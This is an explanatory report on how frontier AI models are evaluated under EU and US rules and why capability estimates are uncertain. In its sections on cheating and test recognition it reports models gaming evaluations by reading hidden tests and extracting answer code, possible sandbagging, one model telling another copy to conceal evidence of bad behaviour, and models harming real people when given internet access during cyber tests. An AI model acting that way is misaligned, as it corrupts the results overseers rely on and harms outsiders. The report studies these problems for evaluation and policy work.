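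The Code addresses several access problems that outside evaluators have complained about. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, access to its internal workings where appropriate, enough time to design and debug their tests, and enough computing power to repeat them. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. The company can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without their permission, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the next test.

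A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. To use this exception, the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk. The company must include a safety margin for errors in this comparison.

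This exception is sensible for minor updates, but on a saturated benchmark, a much more capable model can get the same score as the old one. The reference model can also be one that went on sale before the Code was published, so it may never have had an outside evaluation. However, a model that used the exception apparently can't become the reference for a later model, because it hasn't completed the full assessment. This should stop a series of small increases in capability from adding up to a large one.

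A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and still can't appoint a qualified one. If it does, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

After a bad test result, the company decides whether to release the model by comparing the risk with acceptance criteria it wrote itself. Outside evaluators cannot veto the release.

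The Code is also optional. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may show that it complies with the AI Act in other ways. A company that doesn't sign therefore has no express duty to appoint outside evaluators, but it still has to persuade the Commission that its approach is good enough.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The developer can't lawfully refuse the evaluation and doesn't choose the evaluator.

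The Commission can compel such an evaluation, but it decides case by case whether to do so, so a model can reach the market without one. The Code's first draft would have given the Commission's AI Office a more regular role. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes a passage that named the office as a possible tester before release.

### Illinois

Illinois is the only American state to mandate an outside audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. It became law in July 2026.

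The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

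The auditor has to say whether the company substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and public reports. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, assesses its models against them, and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the company decides what the thresholds are. If the company promises independent capability tests, it has to arrange them, and the auditor should notice if it doesn't, but the auditor has little reason to object if the company never promised any.

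Companies' current promises give them wide discretion over when to use outside evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use them "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will do so "when available and feasible". An auditor would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise. The Illinois Act might discourage firmer promises, because the state can penalise a company for breaking its framework but probably not for writing one that commits it to little.

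The audit could still improve the reporting of capability tests. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who compares the published results with the original records could catch a company that misreports a score.

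The Act's rules on independence are fairly basic. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but doesn't need a licence. The developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. An auditor could probably get most of its income from one developer, unless a court decided that the prospect of further fees was a "financial interest".

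The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of public documents. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read this material on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but must, as far as possible, describe and justify what it removed. The state also receives the redacted copy, so officials may find it as hard as the public does to judge whether the developer removed too much.

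A bad audit doesn't force a developer to withdraw a model. The state's Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its own framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a greater deterrent.

Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. If a developer skips a promised test just after one audit, the next report may be a year away. With about two months between releases, the company could have put out several more models by then.

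### California, Connecticut and New York

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations. Applicants will have to show that they have the expertise to assess an AI system's risks and can manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing organisations, taking into account problems such as false statements and poor cybersecurity.

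California's SB 813 defines independence much as the EU does, but the EU rules out financial, operational and management dependence, while SB 813's equivalent clause omits "financial". Under SB 813, an organisation may charge market rates to a company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result and its financial relationships don't affect its judgement. This is more realistic about who will pay for assessments, but it makes an organisation's dependence on a large customer harder to challenge.

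The law explicitly says that no developer has to use one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Developers may volunteer mainly for legal protection. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The organisations must report each year on their methods and changes in their funding, but not on their findings, so legislators may learn little about models that did badly.

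The final law also defines an audit more narrowly than an earlier version. In that version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, an audit could be an assessment of a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers the internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with state law, though a designated organisation can still test a model's capabilities if a developer asks it to.

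AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and has stricter rules about personal conflicts of interest. According to CalMatters, it bans auditors from auditing a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General.

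Connecticut's pilot, which became law in May 2026 as part of HB 5222, is also voluntary. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state can approve up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A company that fails would presumably go without this benefit. Using state standards is an advantage over the Illinois approach, because a company can't make the assessment easier by writing a less demanding framework. But the pilot concerns AI systems in general, so it may do little to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

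New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that both this law and California's earlier frontier AI law require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator, so neither sets a standard of independence or an evaluation that developers must pass. Advocates wanted compulsory audits in both states, but neither final law includes them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

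None of these state laws requires a developer to let an outsider test its model's capabilities. Illinois requires an audit, while the others let the developer decide whether to have one.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would go further. According to Kalkar and colleagues, independent verification organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess every six months whether the largest developers were reducing catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the evaluation standards. These would matter a great deal because an organisation could assess a developer by testing its models or mostly by reading its own reports.

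The FRONTIER AI Act was still a bill in October 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would also use licensed organisations. DLA Piper (2026) says that developers would hire these organisations, much as banks hired credit rating agencies before 2008. The draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would help evaluators that feared being sued by a developer over a harsh report, but it would also reduce the legal risk of softening one, which could make some evaluators more willing to please their customers.

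Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control. A capability evaluation can show that a model could help with an attack, but it can seldom show that an attack is imminent, because that depends on what people plan to do. A model could therefore cross a capability threshold without meeting the bill's condition for government action.

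### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that called for the government to work with companies on AI innovation and security. The administration then developed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but had not published it by early September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release and objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access to frontier systems. The objection is reasonable, because the public can't judge whether a review is independent without knowing its rules.

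On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee it.

This could improve supervision inside the companies, but external auditors don't necessarily test models for dangerous capabilities. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump as calling the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, so the accord alone wouldn't let a court make a company fix serious problems that an auditor reported.

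### Whether there are enough evaluators

The most practical objection to compulsory evaluation is that there may be too few people to do it properly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but think "momentum is outpacing design". They fear that evaluators could become too dependent on the industry if governments require evaluations before building the institutions to oversee them.

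Business groups have raised a similar concern about quality. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. She warned that a register could encourage poor audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, called the register a good first step and compared AI audits with the audited financial statements that businesses rely on.

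interface, a European think tank, argues that a legal requirement can help to create the missing evaluators. Before the Code was final, it recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after an unsuccessful four-week search. New organisations would then know that there was a market for their work. The Code's second exception is very similar, since 20 business days is normally four weeks. Illinois has taken another approach by delaying its audits until 2028, which MultiState says gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

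These are good replies for audits. Probably only a handful of companies meet both Illinois thresholds, and accounting and security firms already know how to examine internal controls. Capability testing is harder to expand quickly, even with a legal deadline, because the evaluators must first be trained. Evaluating biological risks, for example, requires people who understand both virology and AI models.

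The EU's exception for unsuccessful searches also needs some supervision. A developer that wanted to avoid outside testing could offer unattractive terms and then report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. The Code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, time and resources, so the Commission would have grounds to object, but it would first have to check what the developer had offered.

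### Who sets the terms of voluntary schemes

The main objection to voluntary schemes is that they let the company set the terms. Kalkar and colleagues think independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few powerful companies.

Supporters of voluntary evaluations can reply that these have moved faster than the law and have sometimes been more thorough. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, nearly two years before the Illinois audits begin. A company and an evaluator can also change their agreement within weeks of discovering a new risk, while legislators may take years to change a statute. These are real advantages, and a law that replaced such agreements with a narrow annual audit would make oversight worse.

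A law can set a minimum and still let companies do more. Anthropic and OpenAI could write their promises about embedded evaluators into their frameworks, with specific terms on access and publication. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would have to check whether they had kept those promises, and the Attorney General could seek penalties if they hadn't. A company could remove a promise from its framework, but it would have to publish the change and explain it within 30 days.

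## Why capability estimates are uncertain

An estimate of a model's capabilities may be wrong by a large factor, even when the law requires outside testing and the evaluator is competent and has no stake in the result. Errors can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is, and more testing reduces only some of them.

### Too few hard tasks

Many estimates of AI capabilities depend on a few difficult tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, for example, METR gives it software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve relating length to the chance of success, and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. Tasks near that length are the most informative, because the model could pass or fail them. For recent models, these are the long tasks, and there are few of them. In the set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, only 31 would take a skilled person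 eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The previous set had only 14 long tasks. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4.8 hours, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 21 hours. The new set gave 5.3 hours, and its extra tasks narrowed the interval to between 2.8 and 12 hours. The choice of tasks also affected the estimates themselves. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Such errors can therefore make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

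Running the same tasks again does little to reduce the error that comes from testing a model on only a few tasks. Suppose a model reliably solves half of all long cyber tasks and reliably fails the other half. If an evaluator picks six of these tasks at random, the measured success rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 20 percentage points, however many times the model attempts each one. With 24 different tasks, the standard error falls to about 10 points.

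According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's estimates of longer time horizons in cyber security likewise rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

### Tools, computation and further training

The elicitation gap nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured one part of this gap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) by giving models more computation than usual. They set the budget in tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. They also let models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room and submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from the larger budgets.

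| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
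| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering may have been small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. Evaluators evidently cannot add the same correction to every score.

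McFadyen and colleagues also looked at AISI's earlier results on 71 hacking exercises. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. Newer models generally achieved more at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget could understate ability by more with each generation.

Feedback also affected scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9.3 points when the model wasn't told whether its answers were right and 25.2 points when it was. Which figure is fairer for a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on the threat, because a hacker can often find out immediately whether an attack has worked, while someone following laboratory advice may have to wait days.

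Extra computation does not help with every kind of security work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more computation raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but did not meaningfully improve scores on a test of defensive work.

Better tools can also raise a score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models with only basic scaffolding to models with the best scaffolding from outside developers. On a software engineering test in late 2024, the best scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The difference later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolding had become less important or the test had become too easy. METR found smaller effects when it moved its older tasks to new evaluation software. Two of the five models it compared scored significantly higher with the old software.

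Developers may also keep training a model after the evaluators have finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of an early version in April 2026. That version completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, but did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. A later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

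Evaluators sometimes have to accept weaker elicitation for safety reasons. AISI used to give models internet access during some cyber tests, because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in a small number of runs, models used this access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls on internet access. AISI was right to do this, but a criminal using the same model would not face these controls.

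More testing reduces the elicitation gap if evaluators use it to try new methods and larger budgets, but they can't tell when the gap has closed.

### Tests that have become too easy

Saturation also makes a model look weaker than it is. The longest task in the set AISI uses for its cyber time horizons would take an expert 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI can't tell from these tasks whether the model could also complete one that would take an expert a week.

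AISI got these results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million in its simulated networks. Without the 2.5 million limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The limit is a sensible way to compare models over time, but by design it understates what they can do. A developer that compared a time horizon measured this way with a capability threshold could easily conclude that a model was safer than it is.

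Evaluators have to replace saturated tests with harder ones, which can also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. Two models did so the first time AISI used it.

### One model, three time horizons

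Cheating can distort an estimate in either direction. METR defines it as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

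The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

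All three methods have problems. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success can credit the model with programming skills it doesn't have, although breaking into hidden files is also a skill and may be the more important one for a cyber threshold. Discarding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

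METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied instead on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

This conclusion was reasonable, but a working test would have provided stronger evidence. METR had to rely on the developer for the scores. The trend helped predict what a typical new model could do, but evaluations are most needed for atypical models. For example, in February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

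More attempts at the same tasks would probably produce more cheating. Better tasks can help, and METR had already removed or rewritten some that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

More than one evaluator has found this problem, and it affects several models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. Even a fairly low rate can greatly affect a time horizon estimate if most of the cheating occurs in the longest tasks.

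### Models that recognise a test

A model that sandbags makes itself look weaker than it is, and may leave less evidence than one that cheats. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when evaluators told them to, but it had no evidence that any model had tried to do so spontaneously. This is reassuring about the models of that time, though researchers can report only the sandbagging they detect.

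METR later saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol could recognise a test. The model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of bad behaviour. None of this shows that GPT-5.6 Sol held back on a capability test, and its cheating, if anything, made it look more capable. But recognising a test is one of the abilities a model would need to sandbag selectively.

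Repeated tests are unlikely to expose a model that always sandbags. Evaluators may learn more by reading its chain of thought, if the reasoning written there is honest. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training the model against its chain of thought, because such training could push a model to hide its intentions.

### When the proxy is a poor guide

A proxy task that differs too much from the harmful one can make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues suggest checking how well people's performance on a proxy predicts their performance on similar tasks. Their example of a strong result is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks.

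That standard is modest because almost three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Researchers would also have to check the proxy against other safe tasks and assume the relationship holds for the dangerous task. Repeating the proxy task would make its score more precise, but no more relevant to the dangerous task.

How much this matters depends on how closely a safe test can resemble the harm, and safe tests can do so much more closely in cyber security than in biology.

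### Cyber attacks on simulated networks

Evaluators can build a network, tell a model to attack it, and see whether the model gets in. One such test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in the comparison in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

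But The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with planted weaknesses. Zero Energy, which AISI built with the security company SpecterOps, has stronger defences and no planted route. A model has to take control of the research division's Windows systems and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. If AISI had tested the model only on The Last Ones, it could not have known how much difference better defences would make.

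The two newer models succeeded every time, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, not counting one that an infrastructure fault cut short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

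Several features of the test made the attack easier than it might be in reality:

- A misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation.
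- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other features may have led AISI to underestimate the models. The models had no internet access, and AISI thought that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The network was also smaller and tidier than a real company's, which probably has more forgotten weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

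The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability to attack this network under these conditions. But the 100% success rate is not a floor for attacks on real companies, where a good security team might notice the intruder and shut it out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly said that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

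Evaluators can investigate most of these doubts by changing the simulation. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from both outside and inside the network. It could also add defenders and see how often they stop the attack. These changes would reduce the uncertainty about real attacks, but they would take time to build.

The results can also help estimate expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate this for each type of attack as

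number of attempts per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack.

A simulated network provides some evidence about the probability that an attack will succeed, but none about how many people will try one or how much damage they will do. Anterola and colleagues describe the values they use as illustrative. When they applied the same approach to biology, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

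### Biology without the harmful outcome

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people cause an epidemic, so evaluators combine written tests, expert judgement and uplift trials that use harmless materials.

A model that scores well on written tests may not be able to manage every part of a practical project. Experts with doctorates scored 38% on AISI's set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, and by late 2025 the best models exceeded that baseline by up to 60%. But at that time, models still struggled to design plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

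Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that experts disagree considerably about how much AI adds to biological risk. Researchers also asked experts to predict the results of the largest laboratory trial so far, and the predictions give some direct evidence of how experts can go wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on this trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without scientific instruction, on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that carried a fluorescent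 marker.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This interval is too wide to tell whether AI helped. The low end would mean that AI cut the success rate by about three-quarters, and the high end would mean that AI raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79.

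The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both the success rates and the benefit of AI. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

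The usual formula gives a rough idea of how many people a conclusive trial would need. To have a 90% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

With p₁ at 6.6% and p₂ at 13.2%, n is about 425 people per group, more than five times as many as in this trial. More testing would reduce the uncertainty, but supervising 850 beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks would be expensive.

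Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small decrease in the success rate and more than a doubling.

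Whether 2.62 counts as substantial depends on the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, and the trial is good evidence against an effect that large for these models and users. The trial is much less reassuring for a developer worried about a twofold increase. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that researchers test directly whether an effect is small enough to be acceptable, because a statistically insignificant result doesn't show that it is.

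The trial has some limits that more participants would not fix. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the work. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more skilled users might have got more help. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, was one of two funders. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the people assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

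The models are also old. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. By December 2026, even these two models were 16 months old. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a newer model may make fewer of those mistakes. It might still be little help with manual skills, for which both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

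Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using existing trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was worrying. This would be much faster than repeating an eight-week trial for every release. But benchmark scores must reliably predict success in the laboratory for this to work, and in Hong's trial, models that did very well on biology benchmarks gave beginners at most modest help.

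## How a safety margin is set and calculated

If a developer can't remove an error from a capability estimate, it can allow for the error by acting before the measured score reaches the threshold. It then has to decide how early to act. The decision-maker in the earlier sabotage example picked a margin of five percentage points, but a developer can also calculate one from the test's sampling error, the elicitation gap, and the progress its models could make before the next test.

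Time horizons grow by doubling, so it is easier to express each part as a factor than as a number of hours. (An error of two hours is huge for a model with a one-hour time horizon and trivial for a model with a 100-hour one.) Let s be the factor for sampling error, e the factor for the elicitation gap and g the factor for growth. The developer treats the threshold as crossed when

M × s × e × g ≥ T.

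The alert threshold is therefore T / (s × e × g). This is the earlier rule, M + m ≥ T, with logarithms in place of the original quantities.

### What a run of failures proves

The simplest case of sampling error is a model that fails every attempt. As with a rare behaviour that a test misses, a model with a true success rate of p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator can look for the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

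(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 50 failures, the bound is about 6%. If the true success rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing 50 failures in a row.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
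|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A short run of failures can't show that a model's success rate is very low. In a comparison by Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. The comparison lists their success rates as below 5%, but ten failures only support an upper bound of 26%. Each model would have to fail 59 times in a row to support a bound below 5%. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and GPT-5.3 Codex about 11, which is further evidence that they were unlikely to finish but doesn't establish a 5% bound.

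The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same probability of success. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at each of five tasks. If a model that fails a task once will always fail it, the evaluator has only five independent observations instead of 50, and the bound for similar tasks rises from 6% to 45%.

The formula also assumes that the test conditions resemble those of a real attack. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model that fails ten times with a budget of 100 million tokens may succeed with a larger one. If the model was sandbagging, the bound applies only to its success rate when it holds back.

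A low success rate may still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 6% of independent attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The developer should therefore decide whether its threshold applies to one attempt or to a series.

When a model succeeds in only some attempts, the evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for its success rate. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, which gives an interval from about 3% to 56%. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) say a developer could compare either the average or the upper end of the interval with its threshold. If the threshold were 30%, GPT-5.5's average of 20% would be below it, but the upper end of its interval would be above it. Using the average leaves no margin for sampling error. Raman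 and colleagues also say developers should test a larger sample when the interval overlaps the threshold, which is sensible if they have time.

### Allowing for better elicitation

No similar formula exists for the elicitation gap, because evaluators don't know what methods they have missed. They can estimate it roughly from past errors. A developer could test a model at launch, test it again six months later with the best new tools, and record the ratio of the second score to the first. After doing this for several models, it could use one of the larger ratios as its elicitation factor.

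This would still leave out entirely new kinds of methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a case where someone outside the company finds a method that needs only ordinary access and greatly improves models already on sale. Many users would then suddenly have access to capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw copies people already have or tighten the safeguards on them. The elicitation factor for a downloadable model therefore has to cover everything users may learn to do with it while it remains useful.

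Raman and colleagues recommend a wider margin for such models, and suggest that a developer might set the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. This rule is easy to understand, but its effect depends on the test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, experts scored about 22%. The threshold would therefore be about 11%, and GPT-4o scored about 30% in 2024, so a developer that used this test alone would have classed a fairly weak model as dangerous. If the test measures a time horizon, halving the threshold makes the warning come one doubling earlier, which is only about four months at recent rates.

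### Allowing for progress

Let t be the time until the next test and d the time in which the capability doubles. The growth factor is

g = 2^(t/d).

With tests six months apart and a doubling time of four months, g is 2^1.5, or 2.83. The interval should also include the time needed to run the next test and put stronger safeguards in place. If that takes another two months, g rises to 4.

METR made a similar allowance in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which used an "aggressive extrapolation" of the model's time horizon over the next six months. METR concluded that further development would pose a low risk in the scenarios it considered, provided the trend held. It could not rule out a sharp break in the trend, such as from a breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing power.

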